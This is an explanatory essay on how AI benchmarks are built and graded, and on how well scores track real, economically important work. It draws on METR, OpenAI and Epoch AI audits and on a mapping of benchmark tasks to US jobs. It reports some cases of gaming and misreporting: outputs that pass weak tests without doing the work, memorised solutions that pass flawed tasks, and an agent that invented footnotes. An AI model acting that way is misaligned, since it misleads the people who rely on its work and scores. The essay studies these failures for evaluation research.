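# Do AI benchmarks track economically important skills, and how should indicators of real progress be chosen?

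## What AI benchmarks measure and why mathematics, programming and question answering dominate

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, and much of what the public hears about AI progress is based on those scores. Most of the best-known benchmarks consist of exam-style questions, mathematics problems or programming tasks, but most paid work involves other things, such as managing people, dealing with customers or keeping a project on track for weeks. Judging whether AI is becoming more useful in the economy therefore requires knowing how relevant the scores are to that work.

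GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level questions in chemistry, physics and biology, meant to be hard enough that non-experts fail them even with web access. Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. On its podcast, he drew only a narrow conclusion from a score above 90%, that the model will solve other self-contained graduate-level science problems. GPQA's designers wanted hard questions for experiments on how people can check answers they could not have produced themselves, and did not set out to measure how much a model helps a working scientist. A laboratory chemist also has to decide which compound to make next and explain to a manager why the last batch failed, and a 90% score doesn't show whether a model can do either well.

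### How a benchmark works

A benchmark has four parts: the tasks, the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and limits), the grader (whatever decides whether an output passes) and the score. Three invented items, easier than the real ones, show how the parts fit together.

A question-answering benchmark might include the question "How many signals appear in the proton NMR spectrum of 1,4-dimethylbenzene?" with the options one, two, three and four. The answer is two, because the molecule's symmetry leaves only two kinds of hydrogen atom. The harness only has to send the question, extract the chosen option from the reply and pass it to a program that compares it with the answer key.

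A mathematics item might be "How many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5?" Such numbers end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so four in every ten qualify, or 400 in total. Again, a program compares only the final number with the correct answer, so a lucky guess or a faulty derivation that ends in 400 also passes.

A software-repair item starts from a bug report, for instance that a program reads 03/04 as 4 March for users who chose to write the day first. The model receives the whole codebase and works as an agent, meaning that it uses tools in steps and sees the results until it ends the task. The harness matters much more here because it lets the model open and edit files and run commands, and it stops the run at some limit. The grader then runs software tests to check that those that failed because of the bug now pass and that those that passed before still do. SWE-bench, the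 best-known benchmark of this kind, uses real bug reports from open-source projects.

The limits set for a test can decide its result. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, has been building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. The best systems had not finished the hardest tasks after up to a billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and he did not know whether a larger allowance would have been enough. A claim that a model cannot do a task often means that it did not do it within one particular budget.

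Models and people can also grade outputs. In APEX-Agents, a benchmark of law, consulting and banking tasks, a second model marks the output against a detailed checklist, giving points for, say, naming the contract clause that a data breach violated. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded Google's anonymously submitted proofs by the same process they use for students' work. Human grading costs far more than running a program, but programs also make mistakes. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that SWE-bench Verified, a selected subset of SWE-bench, contains tests that reject working fixes.

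The score is usually the percentage of tasks passed, and it has a margin of error because the number of tasks is finite. For a score *s* on *n* questions, the standard error is roughly √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*). At a score of 90%, this is about 2 percentage points on a test of 200 questions and more than 5 points on a test of 30.

### Why these three kinds of task

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 15 most popular, seven test question answering, four test mathematics and three test programming. The other checks whether a model follows formatting and similar instructions. Announcements are marketing, and developers surely run other tests in private, so the list is better evidence of what the public sees than of what the companies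 know.

Mathematics, programming and question answering probably dominate benchmarks mainly because machines can check the answers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared agent benchmarks with the US labour market and found a heavy concentration on programming. The paper attributes this to "methodological convenience", meaning that benchmark builders favour fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. A program can mark thousands of answers overnight and do so again for each new model, which nobody can do with negotiations or performance reviews.

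Automatic checking also helps developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when software can check whether the model succeeded. The fields that are easiest to test are therefore also among the easiest to train models in, and models may perform better in them partly for that reason.

Tasks in mathematics and programming are also cheaper to find. Mathematics contests produce new problems every year, complete with answers, and open-source projects hold large archives of bugs that somebody has already fixed. Tasks from other occupations rarely come in such a convenient form. *Self-Building Benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) gives the cost of developing and updating tests of real work as the reason for having AI systems write the exams. GPQA is a partial exception, since it needed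 many experts to review one another's questions, but its answers are still easy to mark.

Programming is also commercially important. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives rough US figures of about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and some 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by pay makes the software engineering market about nine times as large as the writing market. The people who build AI systems are also programmers, so they can judge a bug fix without hiring an outside expert.

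Low expectations probably played a part. In the mid-2010s, few researchers working on language models expected them to do paid work, so they may have deliberately chosen cheap, simple tests as stand-ins and then been surprised by how fast the systems improved. Burnham similarly recalled that around 2019 it was not clear that benchmarks correlated with anything, and that their makers put little effort into matching them to tasks anyone cared about. It was also easy then to write a test on which every model scored near zero.

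Benchmark tasks have since moved closer to real work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes a sequence that starts with MMLU, a 2020 collection of exam questions in dozens of subjects. It continues with SWE-bench, which consists of bug fixes, and SWE-Lancer, which consists of freelance programming projects with their actual payments, and ends with OpenAI's own GDPval, which has tasks from 44 occupations. The older tests remain in use, and MMLU was still the tenth most popular benchmark in the 2025 announcements. Baack and colleagues found that mathematics, coding and general question answering lost ground to agent tasks over that year. But Burnham wrote in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026) that most benchmarking to date had covered narrow tasks such as "fixing bugs, solving math problems, writing reports".

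### How quickly tests wear out

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure this for 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. They used this ratio, *R*, to compute an index, exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. The index was at least 0.7, their threshold for high saturation, on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% counted as saturated.

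Those counts depend heavily on the decision to use the square root of the number of questions in the calculation, which is meant to stop a few enormous tests from dominating. If the top five models score between 91% and 94% on a 200-question test, the index is 0.91 ("very high") with the square root but 0.27 ("low") with the full 200. In the team's own check, removing the adjustment hardly changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The ranking therefore looks reliable, but the claim that "nearly half are saturated" is much less so. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can be high when the leading models are all stuck at the same mediocre level.

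Benchmark builders report that their tests quickly become too easy for AI systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual life of a test at "years or even months". Adamczewski planned the recent MirrorCode benchmark as a very hard test, but AI systems were solving many of its early tasks before he had released it. One of the programs they recreated has about 16,000 lines of code, and he guesses, without data, that an engineer working unaided would need several weeks to do the same. GPQA lasted longer. It dates from the end of 2023, and Burnham puts its saturation in the winter of 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was calling the classic benchmark design obsolete. That design uses text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in a few hours, and do better than AI systems.

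A score above 90% on GPQA now does little to distinguish one leading model from another, but it does show that these models can answer most questions of this kind.

### What counts as economically important

"Economically important" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. One is what the economy pays for now. Wang and colleagues measure this by multiplying the number of workers in each occupation by their median salary. They link occupations to skills using O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks and activities. By this standard, a skill is important if many well-paid people spend their time on it.

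The other definition of economic importance is what AI could change. Burnham's candidates include using ordinary computer software quickly and reliably, and talking a less-skilled technician through repairing a machine on a factory floor. Hardly anyone is paid specifically to use a computer, so wage data give that skill little weight of its own, but he expects it to bring a large rise in AI use. Similarly, software developers are a small part of the workforce, but as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, better software can speed up work in many other fields. A programming benchmark might therefore track a skill with large economic effects even if it covers little of the labour market.

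Agency and coherence matter under both definitions, but a one-shot exam question barely tests them. Agency is the ability to pursue a goal without step-by-step instruction, which includes choosing actions, seeking information and recovering from errors. Coherence is the ability to keep actions consistent with the goal and with each other over a long stretch of work.

Ho saw failures of both agency and coherence when he tried to hand over a dull two-hour office job, moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. Anthropic's Claude, working through a browser extension, opened the File menu and then reported that no window had appeared, although Ho could see it on the screen. It found no good workaround and resorted to copying the text block by block. This showed weak agency, since an office worker would have tried the menu again or used another route. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas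 got the main text across, but left out some of the footnotes and invented the ones it added. This showed weak coherence, because the later steps no longer served the goal of publishing the same article. These were the agents of early 2026, and newer ones may well do better.

### Two readings of a high score

Many researchers regard benchmark scores as a usable sign of broad ability if they are read with care. Ho and colleagues found enough common structure to place models and tests on a single scale, and scores in different fields tend to rise together. Burnham says that coding agents have proved useful on many jobs that do not closely resemble the published tests, though he acknowledges that developers may be training on far more kinds of task than outsiders can see. He also thinks people have expected too much of benchmarks. A GPQA score is usually a reliable measure of how well a model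 answers questions like those in GPQA.

The opposing view is that scores mainly show progress on whatever is easy to grade. Ho argues this, although he is the first author of the single-scale paper, in an article for Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, where authors give their own views and not necessarily the organisation's. He compares benchmarking to searching under a streetlight, because automatic scoring restricts tests to clean tasks with definite endings. He also points out that models had matched professionals on GDPval while the economic effects remained muted. Adamczewski says that if he had been told in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA-style questions, he would have predicted a much larger effect on the economy than had appeared by the time models scored 50%. He suspects that long, messy work may be hard to turn into a test at all.

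The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness, but say the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply the automation of a whole profession. Hardly anyone disputes that models do worse on messy work than on tidy tests, but it is less clear whether that gap stays the same size as models improve.

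*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, suggests that benchmarks might track the growth of useful ability even if they are poor guides to its level. This would happen if the length of task a model can handle in real work were a fixed fraction of the length it can handle in a test. If the fraction were one tenth, for example, a model able to finish ten-hour tasks in a test would manage one-hour tasks in an office. Each doubling on the test would then be a doubling in the office too, and real work would trail the benchmark by a constant 3.3 doublings. But if longer jobs bring disproportionately more missing context and more people to consult, the fraction shrinks as tasks lengthen, and a rising score overstates the growth as well. The essay leans towards the fixed fraction but calls the question open, because field experiments were still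 few and their results mixed.

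## Checking what a score is evidence of

Suppose a model scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified and a newspaper concludes that software companies will soon need fewer programmers. That conclusion is several steps away from the score, and it helps to write the steps down:

1. The model's fixes pass the tests on 70% of these bug reports.
2. The model can fix about 70% of bugs like these.
3. It can fix them inside a real software team, to that team's standards.
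4. It can do a programmer's job.
5. A company that uses it produces more software, or the same amount with fewer people.

Each statement needs evidence that the previous one doesn't supply. Passing tests shows that a model can fix bugs only if the tests distinguish good fixes from bad ones, the model has not seen the answers, and the sampled bugs resemble the rest. Someone who works in a real team has to check whether the fixes would be acceptable there. How far the result extends to a whole job depends on how much of the job consists of fixing well-described bugs. Even a model that did the whole job might not raise output if, for example, its work sat in a queue waiting for approval.

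### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Designers of school and psychological tests call this the problem of validity. Samuel Messick, one of their main theorists, held that validity is how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score. On his view, nobody can say whether GPQA is valid until they know what someone wants to conclude from it. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure in which evaluators list the inferences that lead from the performance to the conclusion and look for evidence for each. Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for a lack of evidence for another.

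*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) contrasts Messick and Kane's account of validity with that of Borsboom, who asks whether a real underlying trait causes the scores. Messick and Kane's account is easier to use when choosing indicators, because one can find out whether a score predicts acceptable bug fixes without first settling whether "reasoning ability" exists inside a model.

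Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply Kane's approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a measurement *M* supports an inference *I* only together with some assumptions *A*, which they write as *M* ∧ *A* → *I*. Their procedure is to state the inference, list the conditions it needs, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

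One of their examples is ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs that dominated computer vision in the 2010s. When other researchers built a new test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore much stronger evidence of which model classifies images better than of how often a model will be right on photographs from elsewhere.

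An argument can also fail when every study in it is sound. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a legal example. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos drafted by an AI research tool. These results do not establish that the reviewed memos are nearly always right, because the tool could miss a decisive court case on one request in five. A fifth of the memos would then be wrong, but both percentages would still be true, since the questions did not test searching and the lawyers were looking for invented citations. Reynolds recommends checking that any two studies joined in an argument match in five respects: the system, the kind of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period.

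A match on all five is still not enough, because averages can hide differences between systems. Reynolds describes a case of this kind, which can be illustrated with invented figures. The system with the lower benchmark score produces 40 defective drafts in 100, mostly with invented citations, and the lawyers catch 38. The system with the higher score produces only 10, but most of them omit a case with no sign of the omission, and the lawyers catch 7. Overall, the lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. Applying that average to each system predicts that four defects will remain for the low scorer and one for the high scorer. In fact two and three remain, so the higher-scoring system produces worse finished work. The prediction requires P(final defect | draft defect, score), but an average catch rate supplies only P(final defect | draft defect).

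A law firm that only wants to decide whether to use a particular tool can avoid most of these problems by checking a sample of its own finished memos, and it then hardly needs the benchmark. But the result of that check may not hold for other firms, and it can't be used to compare tools the firm didn't try.

### A record with four fields

The link between passing a benchmark's tests and doing its tasks is the easiest to check, since many benchmarks publish both their tasks and their graders. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a one-page record for the purpose, with four fields:

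- **Represented activity** is the kind of work that the task stands for. The paper sorts O\*NET's task descriptions into 18 activities, such as record-keeping, troubleshooting and advising.
- **Tested setting** covers the files and tools that the model receives, the role it plays, and the point in the workflow where it starts.
- **Required work product** is what the work has to leave behind for the next person or system.
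- **Evaluated result** is the part of that product that the grader examines.

A score is evidence only about the evaluated result, although people often quote it as if it covered the whole work product.

The paper fills in the record for a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. The model has to write a script that uploads a list of users to a cloud storage location labelled with the date.

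| Field | Where to look | Entry for the upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | Benchmark paper, task description | Carrying out a set procedure; record-keeping |
| Tested setting | Prompt, supplied files, software environment | The model gets the file users.csv, login details and a simulated storage service. It starts from a written request and finishes before any real deployment. |
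| Required work product | Prompt, reference solution, the benchmark's published claims | A script that runs, and a stored file whose rows match users.csv |
| Evaluated result | Test code, checklist, scoring software | Six tests check that the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. None compares its rows with users.csv. |

Hua and colleagues then wrote three scripts that did the task incorrectly. One uploaded five dummy users, another uploaded only the first row of the real file, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. With one added check that compared the stored rows with the source file, all three failed and the correct solution still passed.

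A pass on this task is therefore good evidence that a model can write a working upload script, but not that the right data arrived, which a company moving its customer records would care about most.

Critics can always name something that a real job involves and a test leaves out, so the paper separates an *evaluation gap* from a *scope boundary*. A benchmark has an evaluation gap if the task materials or its own claims require something that the grader doesn't check. The makers should then add the check or claim less. If the requirement comes only from the reader's knowledge of how such work is done in practice, it marks a scope boundary. The score is still sound evidence for what the makers claim, but not for anything broader.

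The unchecked rows in the upload task are an evaluation gap, because the prompt says to upload users.csv. One GDPval task, in which the model has to produce a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for US federal grants, has both an evaluation gap and a scope boundary. The prompt says the tool must work for every type of applicant, but the task's public checklist has no item on that, which is an evaluation gap. A real grants office would also need someone to sign off the assessment and archive it, but neither the task nor GDPval's claims mention this, so it is a scope boundary.

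A benchmark's claims can create a gap even when the prompt doesn't. OfficeQA Pro poses numerical questions about old US Treasury Bulletins, and its makers say it tests reasoning grounded in those documents. Its grader compares only the final number with the right answer, so a model that produced the number from memory or by luck would get the same mark as one that found the correct tables. The makers could turn this gap into a scope boundary by claiming only to test final answers. That would be honest, but it wouldn't help a reader who saw the score in a headline about AI analysts.

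To see how common the problem was, Hua and colleagues read the test code for all 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE's Integration category, in which models connect cloud and business software. In 12 tasks, the tests checked all the output that should have come from the source data against that data. In 10 they checked only some of it, and in 3 they checked none. In 13 tasks, therefore, a model could alter some of the data and still pass. In a task about archiving customer-support tickets, a script passed all 14 tests without ever contacting the ticket system. It uploaded a table with headings but no rows and reported zero tickets.

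The weak tests were mostly in tasks that handle many records at once. Of the 13 tasks with unchecked data, 11 were of this kind, whereas 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks produced a single record or value. This is unfortunate because automation would presumably save the most time on bulk work.

The exact split involves some judgement. Two of the paper's authors classified the tasks separately and agreed on 21 of the 25. A third author later agreed on all 25, but only after the team had clarified its definitions using the same tasks. The audit also did not cover APEX-SWE's other category, in which models diagnose system failures.

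The audit shows that wrong data could pass the tests, but nobody counted how often AI models submit it. For 11 of the 13 tasks, the finding comes from reading the code without running a faulty script. A model that tries to do the task properly may well upload the right rows, but its score doesn't show whether it did.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

To find out how often a grader passes bad work, people who would have to use or maintain that work need to review it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, arranged such a review for SWE-bench Verified in a study published in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024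 and late 2025, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions, and METR did not tell them whether a human or an AI had written it.

METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency among the maintainers. Across the five models, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7.

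To make the adjustment, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and its maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points.

This correction is sensible, but it rests on only 47 changes. The 68% baseline therefore has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published intervals leave out. A back-calculation from METR's averages gives a gap of roughly 16 to 30 points across that range, so there is still a gap, but its size is less certain than the 24.2 figure suggests.

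Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, or passed the tests without fixing the bug. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. The automatic score therefore overstated the improvement in the number of usable changes.

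The models' ranking also changed somewhat. METR estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. GPT-5 ranked second of the five under the automatic tests, at 39 minutes, but tied for last under the maintainers' decisions, at 2 minutes, probably because its code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on both measures but fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length. Still, they suggest caution about generalising from ImageNet, because a ranking that holds on new photographs may change under a stricter standard for good work.

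Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and could not revise its work after feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise theirs in response to reviewers. METR therefore cautions that the results don't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial. The maintainers worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious, but METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI.

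The gap varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. It is unclear whether the gap was growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, but when METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had reported a harsher result on much larger tasks. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two big open-source projects, where it had also run a trial of programmers' productivity. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, four of which had passed, and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood. All four of the passing changes lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation.

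METR also estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the changes that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken the original programmers. None of the changes was finished work, but they may have been useful drafts, depending on how long it takes to check them. These estimates are rough guesses about only four changes. The human-written solutions to these tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study, which may explain much of the difference between "none" and "about half".

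### Tests that reject correct work

METR mostly examined code that had passed, so it was well placed to find graders that were too lenient, while OpenAI started from failures and found graders that were too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws.

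In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a good fix did not need. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that uses a different name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the description. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

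The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, not to the whole benchmark. A strong model had often failed these tasks, so they were more likely to be unfair. OpenAI found flaws in 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the 362 it did not audit. Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks in the full set at 5% to 10%. If no model could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best model at the time of the audit had reached 80.9%, so slow progress near the top may have been due more to the tests than to the models.

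METR's maintainers also reviewed some AI changes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change on only 1 of 27 issues. This conflicts less with OpenAI's finding than it seems to, because OpenAI counted tasks whose tests *could* reject a correct fix, while METR counted correct fixes that the tests *had* rejected. METR's count therefore also depends on whether the models could write a correct fix, and its 27 issues were not a random sample. Neither figure reliably estimates how many points an average model loses to unfair tests.

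OpenAI's other complaint was contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included the tasks or their solutions. This is hard to prevent because the bug reports and fixes are all on the public web. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or specific wording from the problem description, for at least some tasks. In one case Gemini reproduced both when given only the task's identification number.

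Contamination and over-strict tests make each other worse, because knowing the original solution helps most when the tests demand something that nobody could work out from the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning mentions that this parameter was probably added in a later version of the software.

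OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, saying that gains no longer reflect meaningful improvement in software development. Its examples of contamination are convincing, but it did not estimate how many points contamination adds to a score, so we don't know how much of the rise in scores came from memorization.

At the time, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later in 2026 it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review, with five engineers per task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the share of broken tasks as about 30%. Tasks that the filter did not flag were not reviewed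 as closely.

The flaws in Pro could either lower or raise scores. Besides over-strict tests and vague or misleading prompts, the reviewers found tests that accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers identified this last problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent review identified it in 4.1%.

The best score on Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. A model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most 73% by the agent review's count and 66% by the engineers'. Unless the reviewers were badly wrong, the best model was passing dozens of broken tasks. Some of those passes probably came from lenient tests, and others could have come from lucky guesses about unstated requirements or from memory of the original code. Subtracting the broken tasks from a published score would therefore not correct it, and someone would have to run the models again on the sound ones.

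Both audits are OpenAI's own, and OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank. A company that begins an audit with its own model's failures will tend to find excuses for them. But OpenAI published examples that outsiders can check and publicly retracted its advice. An independent audit of a random sample of tasks, including ones that models usually pass, would be better evidence.

### What a reader can check in an hour

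Anyone with access to a benchmark's public tasks can do a small version of these studies. Reviewing software tests takes some programming knowledge, but reviewing a written checklist takes only familiarity with the work it covers.

1. Write down the conclusion in one sentence, naming the system, the kind of task, the conditions, the outcome and the period. "This model can update our customer records unsupervised this year" is specific enough to check. "This model is good at office work" isn't.
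2. Choose five tasks at random, ignoring the showcase examples in the announcement, and fill in the four fields for each. This will take most of the hour.
3. For every requirement in the prompt, find the test or checklist item that would fail if the model ignored it. Then think of a lazy output, such as an empty table or only the first row of the data, and work out whether it would pass.
4. Think of a correct output that the makers may not have expected, such as a different function name or page layout, and work out whether it would fail.
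5. Search the web for a distinctive sentence from the prompt. If the solution turns up on a page older than the model, the model may have trained on it.
6. Find out whether anyone who does this work for a living has reviewed a sample of the outputs that passed, and what share they would have accepted.
7. Rewrite the original sentence so that it claims no more than the checks support. For the upload task, "can move our customer records" would become "can write a script that puts a correctly formatted file in the right place".

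Checking five random tasks will usually reveal a common flaw but can easily miss a rarer one. If half of a benchmark's tasks have weak tests, as in the APEX-SWE audit, the chance that all five look sound is about 3%. If only one task in ten is flawed, that chance is 59%, so finding no flaws in an hour of checking is good evidence only that flaws aren't widespread.

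## Comparing benchmark content with the work people are paid for

A benchmark can have fair tasks and a careful grader and still consist of work that few people are paid to do. Checking for this requires comparing its tasks with a list of what jobs involve. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with 1,016 US occupations.

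### How to map tasks to jobs

The method has five steps, and one person with a spreadsheet could apply a small version of it to a few benchmarks.

1. Choose the benchmarks. The team took those in which a model acts in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some of the tasks correspond to real work. This rule excludes ordinary question-answering tests such as GPQA.
2. Choose the categories. The team built two sets from O\*NET. The *domains* are 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which divide into occupations and their usual tasks. The *skills* are 41 work activities, such as "getting information", under four headings: information input, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output.
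3. Assign the tasks. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and picked every domain and skill that the task involved. To save money, the team drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five until further batches added few new categories. This left a sample of 10,288 tasks.
4. Check some of the assignments by hand.
5. Compare the result with the labour market. For a domain, the team added up employment and pay across its occupations. For a skill, it multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by O\*NET's rating of how important the activity is there, and added up the results.

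The coverage of a benchmark is the share of categories that its tasks touch:

coverage = |φ(*E*)| / |*P*(*T*)|

Here φ(*E*) is the set of categories the model assigned to the tasks *E*, and *P*(*T*) is the set of all categories in the taxonomy *T*. SWE-bench tasks fall into 3 of the 23 job families, so its domain coverage is 13.0%.

Human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the assignments, but the paper gives two different descriptions of this check. In the main text, two annotators reviewed 90 examples and agreed with 90.9% of the domain assignments and 89.3% of the skill assignments. In the appendix, three graduate students reviewed 20 examples from each benchmark, and the agreement figures are 92% and 93%. The students graded existing assignments, which probably produces more agreement than labelling the tasks from scratch would. Errors on this scale could not explain the dominance of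 programming, but they could easily distort a category that holds only 1% of the tasks.

### What the benchmarks contain

Computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, dominates the benchmark tasks but makes up only 7.6% of US employment by the paper's count. The real share is probably lower. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* puts it at 3.4%, the same figure the Bureau gave for May 2024, the year of the paper's employment data. The paper may have double counted some workers, since O\*NET splits some of the Bureau's occupations into several, but this is a guess. The project's website, *AI Agents for Human Work*, leads with the claim that 92.4% of employment lies outside programming. On the official figures it would be 96.6%, so the paper's count understates the mismatch between benchmarks and employment.

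Much of that other employment is physical work, such as roofing, which few tests of software agents would be expected to cover. Wang and colleagues therefore had Claude label each occupation's tasks as digital or physical, and looked for fields that are mostly digital but have few benchmark tasks. The table shows three of these fields, with employment and pay in 2024. The last two columns are calculated from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group*. The pay shares are rough because they are based on the number of jobs multiplied by median pay.

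| Job family | Digital share of its work | Share of benchmark examples | Share of US jobs | Share of US pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 16% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

Management has by far the largest gap, even though a task could count towards several domains, as 77.1% of tasks did. GPT-5 could add management as a second or third label to any task that involved some, but it rarely did.

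The benchmark tasks are also spread unevenly across skills. Two of the 41, "getting information" and "working with computers", account for a disproportionate share, while very few tasks involve interacting with others. According to the paper, these two skills cover less than 5% of employment, although its separate figures for them, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%.

Both numbers depend on how the method divides all employment among 41 activities. An activity of average importance gets 2.4%, and two such activities get about 5%, so a 5% share does not mean that only one worker in twenty needs to get information or use a computer. These two activities are not unusually minor, and "Getting information" is more important than average. The problem is that benchmark builders have concentrated on two activities out of 41.

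Coverage gives a much rosier picture of the same tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Domains touched | Skills touched |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 43 together | 72,342 | 13 of 23 (56.5%) | 35 of 41 (85.4%) |
| GDPval | 220 | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 24 of 41 (58.5%) |
| ColBench | 20,020 | 10 of 23 (43.5%) | 20 of 41 (48.8%) |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 3 of 23 (13.0%) | 7 of 41 (17.1%) |

The counts here are calculated from the paper's percentages. Skill coverage is high because one task can involve several general skills, and a single task is enough to cover a category. A set of benchmarks with ten thousand programming tasks and one negotiation task would count as covering negotiation. Coverage also doesn't depend on how realistic the tasks are. ColBench's coverage is close to GDPval's, but professionals wrote GDPval's tasks, while ColBench's were generated automatically, and Wang and colleagues describe them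 as simplified fragments of real work.

### Reweighting a score

If a test suite has too much programming, one remedy is to weight the model's score in each field by that field's share of employment. The reweighted score is *S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the score in field *i* and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1.

Suppose that 70% of a suite is programming, and that a model scores 80% on those tasks and 30% on the rest. Its ordinary average is 0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 30 = 65%. If programming is weighted at 7.6%, the average falls to 0.076 × 80 + 0.924 × 30, or about 34%. At the official 3.4%, it is about 32%.

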